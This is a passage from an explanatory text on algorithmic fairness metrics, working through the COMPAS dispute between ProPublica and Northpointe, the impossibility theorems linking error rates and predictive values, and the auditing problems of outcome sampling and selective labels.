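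Northpointe complained that counting Medium as a positive prediction inflated the false positive rate. ProPublica replied that the disparity was "starker" when only High counted. With that cut-off, the FPR was 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. Both rates fell, as Northpointe's complaint implies, and the gap between them shrank from 21 points to 11. But the ratio between them rose from about 1.9 to about 3, so the disparity was starker only when measured as a ratio.

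The separate COMPAS score for violent crime shows the same pattern. Its FPR was 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants, while its PPV was 21% and 17%, respectively. The two families of metrics can also differ widely when the outcome is rare. Across all defendants, 28% of those who committed no violent crime got a higher score (the FPR), while 80% of those with a higher score committed no violent crime (the FDR).

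### "Labeled Higher Risk, But Didn't Re-Offend"

Most readers learned of ProPublica's finding from a table in *Machine Bias*. The first row, "Labeled Higher Risk, But Didn't Re-Offend", gives 23.5% for white defendants and 44.9% for Black defendants. The second row, "Labeled Lower Risk, Yet Did Re-Offend", gives 47.7% for white defendants and 28.0% for Black defendants.

The figures are FPRs and FNRs. (The exact figure for Black defendants is 44.85%, which rounds down to 44.8% when carried to more digits.) But the row labels leave out the denominator, which could be any of three:

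| Denominator | First row: white | First row: Black | Second row: white | Second row: Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the group | 14.2% | 21.8% | 18.8% | 14.4% |
| People with that outcome (FPR, FNR) | 23.5% | 44.8% | 47.7% | 28.0% |
| People with that label (FDR, FOR) | 40.9% | 37.0% | 28.8% | 35.0% |

The choice reverses the order of the groups in both rows. Each row label mentions the prediction first, so a reader could easily take the first row to mean "of those labelled higher risk, the share who didn't reoffend", which is the FDR. That reader would believe that a higher-risk label was wrong almost twice as often for Black defendants as for white defendants, when it was wrong slightly less often.

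The caption adds to the confusion by giving 61% as the share of the time that COMPAS "correctly predicts recidivism". This is the PPV for all defendants, since 2,035 of the 3,317 whom COMPAS rated as higher risk reoffended. The table and its caption therefore use different denominators and show neither. ProPublica's methods page is much clearer. It compares "black defendants who did not recidivate" with their white counterparts, and prints the PPV and NPV under each table of counts.

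Northpointe charged that ProPublica had misrepresented one kind of error as the other. In its technical response, ProPublica answered "Not so", saying that Northpointe was describing predictive values, while ProPublica's figures were true and false positive rates. That is right about the arithmetic, but it doesn't address the wording of the row labels. A few lines later, ProPublica wrote that it did *not* report comparisons of the false positive rate and true positive rate. Perhaps it meant a formal joint comparison of the two, since otherwise its answers contradict each other.

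In a less technical reply, which appears beside the technical one in its *July 2016 Archive* (2016), ProPublica made the mistake that Northpointe had alleged. It wrote that "45 percent of black, higher risk defendants were misclassified", compared with 23% of white defendants with comparable scores. The correct figures for defendants labeled higher risk are 37% for black defendants and 41% for white defendants. ProPublica also described 1,488 white defendants as "categorized as higher risk", but 1,488 is the number with no new arrest, and COMPAS had rated 854 as higher risk. The 45% and 23% are also inconsistent with the article's own opening, where ProPublica put the share of higher-risk defendants who went on to commit new crimes at about 60% for both races, which leaves about 40% misclassified in each.

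The philosophy paper *Fairness in machine learning* (Long 2020), which argues against using FPR equality as a test of fairness, also contains an error. It defines the FNR correctly but then prints a formula that divides false negatives by the people who were *not* rearrested. That formula gives 30% for Black defendants (532/1,795) and 31% for white defendants (461/1,488), which hides the actual 20-point gap in FNR.

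The term "true positive rate" was ambiguous before the COMPAS dispute. Linn (2004), a paper on teaching medical statistics that Northpointe cites, notes that textbooks often use it to mean sensitivity, while students, doctors and patients often take it to mean the predictive value. Linn proposes keeping both meanings and distinguishing them by capitalization, which would probably be too easy to miss in a newspaper. Lower-case "fpr" divides the number of false positives by the number of healthy people, and upper-case "FPR" divides it by the number of people who tested positive.

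### What an official knows when reading a score

Northpointe had a more substantial argument than the one about wording. In its July 2016 report, William Dieterich and colleagues called the FPR and FNR "model errors" and the FDR and FOR "target population errors". Hamilton quotes their claim that model errors have "no practical use" for an official who has to assess someone's risk.

A judge who sees a higher-risk label knows the label but not the outcome, so the judge can look up how many people with that label had a new arrest. To use the FPR for the same purpose, the judge would have to know already that the defendant won't reoffend, which would make the score unnecessary.

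In ProPublica's results, 61.2% of the men and 47.5% of the women whom COMPAS rated High reoffended within two years. ProPublica warned that officials might overlook this difference and treat a high-risk woman as if she were as risky as a high-risk man. These rates condition on the rating, and an official could act on them immediately by discounting women's scores. The gap between the sexes is also far larger than the gap between Black and white defendants with the same rating.

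In reply, ProPublica argued that things look different to defendants, especially those whom COMPAS had wrongly rated as future criminals. It quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said that a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and still be biased from a defendant's. This doesn't refute Northpointe's argument, which showed what rate helps an official interpret one person's score. But someone deciding whether the county should use COMPAS at all can use the outcomes recorded over the following two years to check how it rated everyone who did not reoffend.

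Northpointe itself used outcome-based rates when they were favorable. Hamilton found that its 2017 guide for practitioners cites similar false positive and true positive rates across groups in a California county as evidence of "model error fairness". She also searched the company's earlier papers on COMPAS and found neither "model error" nor "target population error". Linn distinguishes a "study population" from a "target population", but is concerned with studies that recruit sick and healthy people separately, which makes the sample's base rate artificial. ProPublica didn't select people that way. Its base rates were still too high because, as Barenstein found, it applied the two-year cut-off only to people without new arrests.

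The biggest problem for Northpointe is that if true and false positive rates are useless to officials, so is its other main piece of evidence, the *area under the curve*, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen person with a new arrest has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without one. Northpointe reported an AUC of 0.69 for both Black and white defendants, and called the match "accuracy equity". But the AUC starts with people whose outcomes are already known, and, as Hamilton notes, it is calculated entirely from true and false positive rates.

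Two groups can also have equal AUCs but very different FPRs. Suppose Northpointe had added two points to every Black defendant's score and extended the scale to 12. Black defendants would still rank in the same order, so their AUC would not change. But more of them would score 5 or above, and their FPR would rise.

### Base rates and the likelihood ratio

Northpointe also objected that ProPublica had ignored the difference in base rates. It attributed the pattern of errors to "unbiased scoring rules" applied to groups with different distributions of scores. For example, if more people in one group have a 60% chance of a new arrest, then more people in that group will correctly receive a high score but have no new arrest, and they will all count as false positives. ProPublica called the idea that higher rearrest rates lead to more higher-risk labels "true, but not the whole story".

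Northpointe claims both that the FPR does not account for the base rate and that it changes with the base rate. These claims are compatible, although Hamilton accuses Northpointe of contradicting itself. The formula for the FPR does not include the base rate, but a group with a higher base rate usually has a larger share of people with high scores in every column of the table, including the column for people with no new arrest.

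ProPublica offered two statistical answers. The first was a regression that predicts whether a person gets a higher-risk label from their race, age, sex, criminal history, current charge and whether they had a new arrest. It found Black defendants 45% more likely to get the label than white defendants who were alike in all these respects. (The 45% applies to the model's reference case, a man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offenses, a felony charge and no new arrest. For people more likely to be labelled higher risk in the first place, the increase is smaller.)

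This regression conditions on the outcome, like the FPR, but also conditions on other facts. Flores and colleagues ran theirs in the opposite direction, predicting new arrests from race and the COMPAS score, which tests sufficiency. They concluded that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias. But the two regressions test different things, because they differ in what they predict and what they hold fixed, so neither could refute the other.

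ProPublica's second answer used the *likelihood ratio*, which is the TPR divided by the FPR. It is 72.0/44.8, or 1.61, for Black defendants and 52.3/23.5, or 2.23, for white defendants. ProPublica wrongly said that the lower ratio for Black defendants means a higher-scoring white defendant is more likely to reoffend than a higher-scoring Black defendant. In its own table, 59% of higher-scoring white defendants and 63% of higher-scoring Black defendants had a new arrest.

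A likelihood ratio measures how much a label should change the odds, and the odds afterward also depend on where they started. Before anyone sees a label, the odds of a new arrest are the number of people with one divided by the number without. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio gives the odds for people labelled higher risk:

| | Odds before the label | Likelihood ratio | Odds after the label | As a percentage (PPV) |
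|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1,901/1,795 = 1.06 | 1.61 | 1.70 | 63% |
| White | 966/1,488 = 0.65 | 2.23 | 1.45 | 59% |

A higher-risk label more than doubles a white defendant's odds of reoffending and raises a Black defendant's by about 60%. ProPublica could have fairly claimed that the label was more informative about white defendants. But Black defendants' odds were higher both before and after accounting for the label. The two groups had different base rates. ProPublica's inference would have been valid if the rates had been equal, and a formula by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova shows exactly how much difference that makes.

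## Converting one family into the other with base rates

An auditor who knows a group's base rate, TPR and FPR can calculate its PPV and FOR, and can likewise calculate TPR and FPR from the base rate, PPV and FOR. The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which converts the share of actual positives who are flagged into the share of flagged people who are actual positives. The calculation also shows why an imperfect decision cannot satisfy both separation and sufficiency when base rates differ.

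### From TPR and FPR to PPV and FOR

Bayes' rule is simplest when written with odds, as in the COMPAS calculation above. If 80% of a group is guilty, the odds of guilt are 4, because the group contains four guilty people for every innocent one. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back into a share.

In a group of N people with base rate p, pN people are guilty and (1 − p)N are innocent. The screen flags TPR × pN guilty people and FPR × (1 − p)N innocent people. Dividing the flagged guilty people by the flagged innocent people gives the odds of guilt after a flag, and N cancels out:

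PPV / (1 − PPV) = p / (1 − p) × TPR / FPR.

The same steps for the people whom the screen cleared give

FOR / (1 − FOR) = p / (1 − p) × (1 − TPR) / (1 − FPR).

In both formulas, p / (1 − p) is the starting odds and the other factor is the likelihood ratio. This ratio is TPR / FPR for a flag, as it was for the COMPAS label, and (1 − TPR) / (1 − FPR) for a clearance. Each is the probability of the decision for a guilty person divided by its probability for an innocent one.

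In both groups, the first screen's likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4, for a flag and 20/80, or 0.25, for a clearance.

| First screen | Odds before | Odds if flagged (× 4) | PPV | Odds if cleared (× 0.25) | FOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 4 | 80% | 0.25 | 20% |
| Group 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 50% | 0.0625 | 5.9% |

A flag multiplies the odds of guilt by four in both groups, so it is equally strong evidence in each. The PPV is lower in Group 2 only because the odds before a flag are a quarter of those in Group 1.

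Under the second screen, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in Group 1 and 6 in Group 2, and a clearance has a likelihood ratio of 0.11 in Group 1 and 0.44 in Group 2. Both ratios are four times as high in Group 2, which exactly cancels its lower starting odds. So when base rates differ, PPV parity requires a flag to be weaker evidence in the group with the higher base rate. In COMPAS, for example, the higher-risk label was weaker evidence about Black defendants than about white defendants.

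### From PPV and FOR to TPR and FPR

The reverse conversion starts from the fact that the screen either flags or clears every guilty person. If s is the selection rate, then

p = PPV × s + FOR × (1 − s).

Solving for s gives

s = (p − FOR) / (PPV − FOR).

The share of the whole group that is both flagged and guilty is PPV × s, and the share that is both flagged and innocent is (1 − PPV) × s. Dividing these by the shares who are guilty and innocent gives

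TPR = PPV × s / p and FPR = (1 − PPV) × s / (1 − p).

The second screen has a PPV of 60% and an FOR of 10% in both groups, and the formulas recover its other rates:

| Second screen | s | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | (0.5 − 0.1) / 0.5 = 80% | 0.6 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 96% | 0.4 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 64% |
| Group 2 | (0.2 − 0.1) / 0.5 = 20% | 0.6 × 0.2 / 0.2 = 60% | 0.4 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 10% |

The formula for s is undefined if the PPV equals the FOR. In that case the decision carries no information about the outcome, and any selection rate is possible.

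The base rate is a weighted average of the PPV and the FOR, so it lies between them. The agency therefore could not match the second screen's PPV of 60% and FOR of 10% in a third group where 5% or 70% of people are guilty. Separation has no such restriction, because a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% are arithmetically possible at any base rate.

Sufficiency also makes the gap in selection rates larger than the gap in base rates, while separation makes it smaller. Under sufficiency, the gap in selection rates is the gap in base rates divided by PPV − FOR. For the second screen, this is 30 points divided by 0.5, or 60 points. Under separation, the gap in selection rates is the gap in base rates multiplied by TPR − FPR. For the first screen, this is 30 points times 0.6, or 18 points.

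### Why an imperfect decision cannot satisfy both

Suppose that two groups have different base rates but the same TPR, FPR and PPV. Multiplying out the formula for the PPV, to allow for rates of zero, gives

p / (1 − p) × TPR × (1 − PPV) = FPR × PPV.

The right-hand side is the same in both groups. On the left, TPR × (1 − PPV) is also the same, but the odds multiplying it differ, so the equation can hold in both groups only if TPR × (1 − PPV) is zero. Either the TPR is zero and the decision has no true positives, or the PPV is 100% and it has no false positives. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) gives the proof in this form. The proof assumes that the screen flags at least one person in each group, since PPV is otherwise undefined.

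An imperfect decision can have the same TPR, FPR and PPV in two groups even when their base rates differ. Suppose the agency flags only people who confess, innocent people never confess, and 40% of guilty people confess in each group. The TPR is then 40%, the FPR is zero and the PPV is 100% in both groups, although the agency misses 60% of the guilty. Many summaries leave out this exception. For example, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) write in *The Possibility of Fairness* that a decision can match on all three rates only if it is perfect or the base rates are equal.

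Requiring FOR parity as well rules this case out, since the FOR is 37.5% in Group 1 and 13% in Group 2. The two formulas for selection rates show why. If separation and sufficiency both hold, then multiplying the base-rate gap by TPR − FPR must give the same answer as dividing it by PPV − FOR, so

(TPR − FPR) × (PPV − FOR) = 1.

Each bracket lies between −1 and 1, so either both equal 1 and every decision is correct, or both equal −1 and every decision is wrong. *Beyond Impossibility* (Gultchin, Giffard-Roisin and colleagues, 2022) also lists the always-wrong classifier as an unavoidable exception.

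The best-known version of the formula comes from Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

This is the formula for the PPV rearranged, with 1 − FNR in place of the TPR. If two groups have the same PPV but p differs, the FPR and the FNR cannot both be equal across the groups. But one of them can be, as these rates for the welfare agency show. All three rows have a PPV of 60% in both groups.

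| | TPR, Group 1 | FPR, Group 1 | TPR, Group 2 | FPR, Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second screen | 96% | 64% | 60% | 10% |
| PPV parity and TPR parity | 60% | 40% | 60% | 10% |
| PPV parity and FPR parity | 15% | 10% | 60% | 10% |

In the last row, innocent people face the same risk in both groups, but the agency catches only 15% of the guilty people in Group 1. Scores have a similar limitation. According to *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, Pleiss and colleagues found in 2017 that a well-calibrated score can satisfy one error-rate constraint but not two, and that even satisfying one essentially requires randomizing some predictions.

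### The conflict for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the corresponding result for graded scores. They consider three conditions:

- *Calibration within groups*: among people in any group with score s, a share s have Y = 1.
- *Balance for the positive class*: people with Y = 1 have the same average score in every group.
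- *Balance for the negative class*: people with Y = 0 have the same average score in every group.

Let y be the average score of guilty people and x the average score of innocent people. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to the number of guilty people in it, so the group's average score equals its base rate:

(1 − p)x + py = p, or x = p / (1 − p) × (1 − y).

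This has the same structure as Chouldechova's formula. If p differs between the groups but x and y do not, the only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, so every guilty person scores 1 and every innocent person scores 0.

The three conditions are therefore compatible only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. When base rates are equal, a score that gives everyone the base rate satisfies all three, although it cannot tell people apart. The proof makes no assumption about where the scores come from, so, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, it applies to human decision-makers as much as to algorithms.

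Suppose we turn the second screen into a score by giving 0.6 to everyone it flags and 0.1 to everyone it clears. The score is calibrated within both groups, but average scores still differ between them. Guilty people average 0.58 in Group 1 and 0.40 in Group 2, while innocent people average 0.42 in Group 1 and 0.15 in Group 2.

*An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) shows that the conflict remains even if calibration is replaced with *base rate tracking*, a weaker condition that has recently been advocated as an alternative. Base rate tracking requires only that the gap between a group's average score and its base rate be the same in both groups. A score that overstated everyone's risk by ten points could satisfy this condition without being calibrated.

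The conflict remains because, under the balance conditions, a group's average score is x + p(y − x), where p is its base rate and x and y are the average scores of people with negative and positive outcomes. The two groups' averages therefore differ by the base-rate gap times y − x. Base rate tracking requires this difference to equal the base-rate gap, so y − x must be 1, and prediction is again perfect. The proof relies only on the averages, not on what any individual score means.

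### Two calculations on COMPAS

The conversions show what would follow if COMPAS exactly satisfied either criterion at the base rates in ProPublica's data, which were 51.4% for Black defendants and 39.4% for white defendants.

First, if white defendants had the TPR and FPR that Black defendants had, a higher-risk label would have a likelihood ratio of 1.61 and would raise their odds of a new arrest from 0.65 to about 1.04. Their PPV would be 51%, compared with 63% for Black defendants. COMPAS would label about 56% of white defendants higher risk instead of 35%, and 667 white defendants with no new arrest would get that label instead of 349.

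If both groups had a PPV of 61% and an FOR of 31%, values between the groups' actual rates, Black defendants would have a selection rate of 68% and an FPR of 55%. White defendants would have a selection rate of 28% and an FPR of 18%.

| Black / white | TPR | FPR | PPV | FOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 72% / 52% | 45% / 23% | 63% / 59% | 35% / 29% |
| Equal TPR and FPR | 72% / 72% | 45% / 45% | 63% / 51% | 35% / 25% |
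| Equal PPV and FOR | 81% / 43% | 55% / 18% | 61% / 61% | 31% / 31% |

These are arithmetic consequences of the base rates. They don't show that the COMPAS score could be used to make such decisions, because that depends on how well the score separates people in each group.

The last row shows that removing the four-point gap in PPV and the six-point gap in FOR would widen the FPR gap from 21 points to 37 at these rates. If COMPAS satisfied sufficiency exactly, as Northpointe's preferred criterion requires, it would therefore violate separation much more than it does now, and the disparity that ProPublica reported would be larger.

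Chouldechova describes the differences in COMPAS's error rates as a direct consequence of having PPV parity when base rates differ. Her formula does prove that some difference must exist, but it doesn't fix the size. The FPR for Black defendants is 1.91 times the FPR for white defendants, and the formula splits this ratio into three factors:

1.91 = 1.63 × 0.85 × 1.38.

The factor of 1.63 comes from the difference in base rates. The 0.85 comes from the slightly higher PPV for Black defendants, which lowers their FPR, and the 1.38 comes from their higher TPR, which raises it. With equal PPVs and equal TPRs, the FPR for Black defendants would still have been 1.63 times as high.

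### How close a decision can come to satisfying both

In practice, an auditor may allow small differences in rates between groups. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, even then, a score can nearly satisfy their three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. Gultchin and colleagues prove a similar result for yes-or-no decisions, for which the PPV, NPV, TPR and TNR must all be close to 100%, or all close to zero, unless the base rates are nearly equal.

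How near is "nearly"? Smola and Smola have a bound that gives numbers. Suppose that a score is calibrated within groups, and that the average scores of guilty people differ by at most some tolerance between the groups, as do those of innocent people. Then the average distance between a person's score and their outcome, coded as 0 or 1, is at most

tolerance / base-rate gap.

In the welfare example, the base-rate gap is 30 points. A tolerance of 5 points would require scores to be within 17 points of the truth on average, but the second screen's average error is 42 points in Group 1 and 24 in Group 2. The COMPAS gap is 12 points, so the same tolerance allows an average error of 41 points. A score that gave everyone 50% would be off by 50 points, so this bound hardly restricts anything. A tolerance of 1 point would reduce the permitted error for COMPAS to about 8 points. Whether the impossibility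 matters in practice therefore depends largely on how large the tolerance is relative to the base-rate gap.

Bell and colleagues counted the workable combinations of FPR, FNR, PPV and base rates on a grid of percentage points. The count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a 10-point tolerance. With a 5-point tolerance, they found solutions when base rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes by up to 20.

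They also found more solutions when base rates were close to 50%. The odds formula explains this. If a flag has a likelihood ratio of 4, base rates of 40% and 50% produce PPVs of 73% and 80%. Base rates of 10% and 20% are also ten points apart, but produce PPVs of 31% and 50%.

They then searched five real datasets for lists of people that a decision-maker could select while keeping all three rates close across groups. Only 3 of 32 combinations of outcome and group had no such list of any length. One of the 3 was a German-language exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones. The base rates of racial groups in New York commuting data differed by more, up to 21 points, but were closer to 50%, and suitable lists could cover up to 55% of the sample.

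These results are encouraging but weaker than they look, because the search chose people using their true outcomes, which would not be available to a real model. The search shows that suitable lists exist, but Bell and colleagues leave open how to find a model that would produce one.

Short lists may also pass simply because their TPRs are low. In a diabetes dataset, 90% of women and 45% of men had the condition, yet suitable lists existed when the list covered 5% to 10% of people. A list covering 5% of people, with a PPV of 70%, has an overall TPR of about 6%. At that level, a tolerance of five points could let one group's TPR be several times the other's.

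The search also left out the FOR, and a disparity can move there. At the COMPAS base rates, for instance, the following rates keep the TPR, FPR and PPV within five points:

| | TPR | FPR | PPV | FOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 48% | 30% | 63% | 44% |
| White defendants | 53% | 25% | 58% | 29% |

The FOR gap is 15 points, more than double the actual gap. An auditor who checked only three of the four rates, with a five-point tolerance, would approve these decisions without noticing that a low-risk label had become much less reliable for Black defendants.

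Benger and Ligett, in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, replace the single tolerance with a curve. They measure a predictor's departure from each criterion with information-theoretic quantities that are zero when the criterion holds exactly. The curve gives the smallest possible departure from sufficiency for each level of departure from separation. If the model's data contain everything that a person's group reveals about the outcome, the curve slopes downward and flattens as it approaches full sufficiency. Near that end, accepting a small departure from sufficiency can therefore bring a relatively large improvement in separation. The COMPAS calculation is similar, but it compares only two points and doesn't establish that either lies on the curve.

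They also show that when developers remove race or sex from the data, no predictor can satisfy sufficiency exactly if the remaining data reveal less about a person's group than the outcome does. The auditor then has to accept some departure from sufficiency, even without asking for separation.

The strict conflict also depends partly on outcomes being yes-or-no. Benger and Ligett give an example that amounts to tossing three coins, which are fair in one group and land heads a quarter of the time in the other. The outcome is the exact sequence of heads and tails, and the prediction is the number of heads. The sequence fixes the number of heads, so separation holds. Among people with two heads, for example, the three possible sequences are equally likely in both groups, so sufficiency holds too. Yet the groups have different distributions of outcomes, and the prediction doesn't always identify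 the sequence.

### Adding equal selection rates

The conflict extends to independence, the requirement of equal selection rates. Smola and Smola prove that when base rates differ, no useful score except a perfect one can satisfy any two of independence, separation and sufficiency. For a yes-or-no decision, the formulas for selection rates are enough to show what happens to each pair:

- **Independence and separation.** The gap in selection rates is the base-rate gap times TPR − FPR. It is zero only if the TPR equals the FPR, so the decision is as uninformative as the judge's twenty-sided die.
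- **Independence and sufficiency.** The gap in selection rates is the base-rate gap divided by PPV − FOR. It is never zero, so no decision satisfies both.
- **Separation and sufficiency.** The decision must be perfect, or wrong about everyone.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan had already identified all three conflicts. Smola and Smola (2026) mainly contribute a new way to derive them. They first prove that, even when base rates are equal, no finite checklist of fairness criteria can guarantee that two groups' data are alike, because some further criterion will always detect a remaining difference. They then derive the older conflicts by considering a checklist long enough to detect every difference in the scores.

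*The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) considers another measure, the ratio of predicted to actual occurrences, which is the selection rate divided by the base rate. This ratio equals TPR / PPV. Under the first screen, it is 1 in Group 1 and 1.6 in Group 2, and under the second, these values are swapped. A decision can have the same ratio in both groups while its TPR and PPV both differ, so equalizing the ratio does not ensure parity in either.

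### What the conflict leaves undecided

An auditor can resolve the contradiction by giving up separation, sufficiency or part of each, and none of these proofs shows which choice is right. Kleinberg and colleagues say they don't intend to recommend how to handle the conflict. Gultchin and colleagues write that Northpointe's choice of calibration for COMPAS can be questioned only "outside the realm of mathematical reasoning". The same is true of ProPublica's choice of error rates.

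The proofs also take the base rates as given, though people may change their behavior in response to the decisions. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, model a designer who can change the consequences of a decision, such as the size of a fine. The designer first adjusts the decisions, partly by randomizing, so that the TPR and FPR match across groups, and then adjusts the consequences until the same share of each group chooses to comply. The base rates are then equal, so the PPV and FOR match too. For example, if the fraud rate in Group 1 fell to 20%, the first screen would have a PPV of 50% and an FOR of 5.9% in both groups.

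The two groups might then face different consequences for the same decision. To bring fraud in Group 1 down to Group 2's level, the agency might have to fine flagged members of Group 1, including innocent ones, more heavily than flagged members of Group 2. Penn and Patty find that equal consequences are compatible with both statistical criteria in a broad set of circumstances, but there is no guarantee that a given agency will be in one of them. Their result comes from a mathematical model of how people respond to incentives, and applying it requires the designer to know how strongly each group would respond.

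## Collecting the data each family needs

In the running example, the true outcomes of all 2,000 people eventually become known. Real auditors usually have to choose whom to check, because every check takes an investigator's time. If they sample people by decision, the PPV and the FOR stay correct but the TPR and the FPR do not, and the reverse is true if they sample by outcome.

### Sampling by decision or by outcome

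Suppose an auditor checks a random fraction j of the flagged people in a group and a random fraction k of the cleared people. On average, the sample contains jTP, jFP, kFN and kTN people in the four cells, so

sample PPV = jTP / (jTP + jFP) = TP / (TP + FP), but

sample TPR = jTP / (jTP + kFN).

The fraction j cancels out of the PPV, and k cancels out of the FOR. The TPR and FPR each use both rows of the table, so they are generally wrong unless j equals k. Sampling by outcome applies a separate fraction to each column, so the fractions cancel out of the TPR and FPR but distort the PPV and FOR.

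Take the first screen in Group 1. The agency verifies all 500 flagged people and a random 10% of the 500 cleared people, and on average it finds:

| Group 1, first screen | Guilty | Innocent | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged (all)** | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| **Not flagged (10%)** | 10 | 40 | 50 |

The PPV is still 80% and the FOR is still 20%. But the TPR appears to be 400/410, or 97.6%, when it is really 80%, and the FPR appears to be 100/140, or 71.4%, when it is really 20%.

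Counting each cleared person in the sample ten times corrects this. It restores the 100 false negatives and 400 true negatives, which give the correct TPR and FPR. This works only if the agency picked the 50 people at random. If investigators had picked them by following up tips, the sample would contain too many guilty people, and counting each person ten times would multiply that error by ten.

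An auditor who skips the weighting may still judge exact parity correctly, because equal TPRs stay equal if the agency uses the same two fractions in both groups. But unequal TPRs move closer together. Under the second screen, the TPRs of 96% and 60% would appear as 99.6% and 93.8%, reducing the apparent gap from 36 points to about 6.

Suppose a researcher samples Group 2 by outcome, keeping all 200 guilty people and a random 200 of the 800 innocent ones. Machine-learning developers often balance their data this way when the outcome is rare.

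| Group 2, first screen | Guilty (all) | Innocent (a quarter) | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| **Not flagged** | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The TPR is still 80% and the FPR 20%, but the PPV has risen from 50% to 80% and the FOR from 5.9% to 20%. The new PPV and FOR match Group 1's because balancing raised Group 2's base rate to 50%. An auditor working from balanced data would wrongly conclude that the first screen satisfies sufficiency as well as separation. Either counting each innocent person four times or putting the real base rate into the odds formula corrects the error.

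ProPublica sampled by outcome, apparently by accident, when it applied its two-year cut-off only to people without new arrests. Its records ended around 1 April 2016, so people screened after 1 April 2014 could enter the COMPAS dataset only by being arrested again, and *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* counts 998 who did. Removing them has these effects:

| All defendants | ProPublica's data | Corrected |
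|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| PPV | 61% | 52% |
| FOR | 31% | 24% |
| FPR | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| FNR | 37.4% | 37.3% |

The FPR is identical because it is calculated only from people with no new arrest. The FNR could have changed, but the 998 extra people had much the same scores as the other people with new arrests. COMPAS had labelled 62% of the 998 higher risk, compared with 63% of the others.

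ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds after the correction. The PPVs fall from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants, so the gap on Northpointe's preferred measure grows from about four points to about six. Barenstein notes that neither Northpointe nor Flores and colleagues spotted the mistake when they reanalyzed the data.

### Selective labels

Often the decision determines whose outcome anyone learns. A welfare agency finds fraud only where it investigates, and a bank sees repayment only from people it lent to. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring, policing, credit and financial auditing.

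If the agency investigates only the people whom its screen flags, the PPV is the only one of the four main rates it can calculate. A bank never sees what refused applicants would have done, so the rate it can calculate depends on how the decision is coded. If D = 1 means that the bank granted the loan and Y = 1 that the borrower repaid, the bank can calculate the PPV. If D = 1 means that the bank refused someone as a likely defaulter, it can calculate only the FOR.

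Selection rates need no outcomes at all. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) leaves demographic parity out of its study for this reason.

If the agency knows outcomes only for flagged people, an auditor who uses only those outcomes will calculate a TPR and an FPR of 100% in every group, because everyone known to be guilty or innocent was flagged. This looks like perfect separation, but the data are consistent with a wide range of values. In Group 1, anywhere from none to all of the 500 cleared people might be guilty, so the first screen's TPR could be anywhere from 44% to 100% and its FPR from 17% to 100%.

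The gap is harder to notice when the auditor is testing a new model on old human decisions, because the known outcomes then include both people the model would flag and people it would clear. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes working on such a test for a small-loans company. When loan officers had approved a loan the model would have refused, the company could see whether the borrower repaid, but when officers had refused a loan the model would have approved, it had no repayment data. If applicants in this second group make up 10% of the total, the share of applicants to whom the model would make a bad loan can be known only to within a range of ten percentage points.

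The missing errors are also mostly of one kind. As D'Amour points out, a lender can see the bad loans that cost it money, but it can't see when it has hurt applicants by refusing people who would have repaid. In bail cases, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that accuracy measured on released defendants may overstate true accuracy if the people judges jailed would not have reoffended.

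Researchers have several partial remedies:

- **Lenient and strict judges.** Where courts assign cases to judges almost at random, a lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict one would have jailed, and so reveals their outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) traces this method to two studies of bail decisions. It cannot help with defendants whom every judge would jail.
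- **Filling in outcomes.** A model can predict the missing outcomes from the known ones. But a model trained on people whom officials selected has learned about that kind of person, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains, and others may differ in ways that nobody recorded. Another option is to assume that experts were right whenever they consistently agreed, which rules out finding a bias that they shared.
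- **Randomized trials.** Suppose a bank randomly assigns applicants to loan officers with or without a model's advice. Both sets of applicants should contain the same share of future defaulters, so if advised officers approve three more defaulters per hundred applicants, they must also refuse three fewer. D’Amour describes a proof by Ben-Michael and colleagues that such a trial identifies the difference in errors exactly, even though nobody sees what the refused applicants would have done. It doesn't give the number of defaulters in either set, so it doesn't give a TPR.

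The simplest remedy is to check some people at random, whatever their screening result. Agencies can do this for benefit fraud, where an investigation can usually establish whether someone committed it. It is much harder in bail, where it would mean releasing some defendants at random.

### Two audits of benefit-fraud models

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency pays an allowance to parents who take time off to care for sick children, and it used a machine-learning model to choose which claimants to investigate. The agency refused to release data on the model. *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes how Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, instead got data from a government body that supervises the agency. The data covered 6,129 people investigated in 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random.

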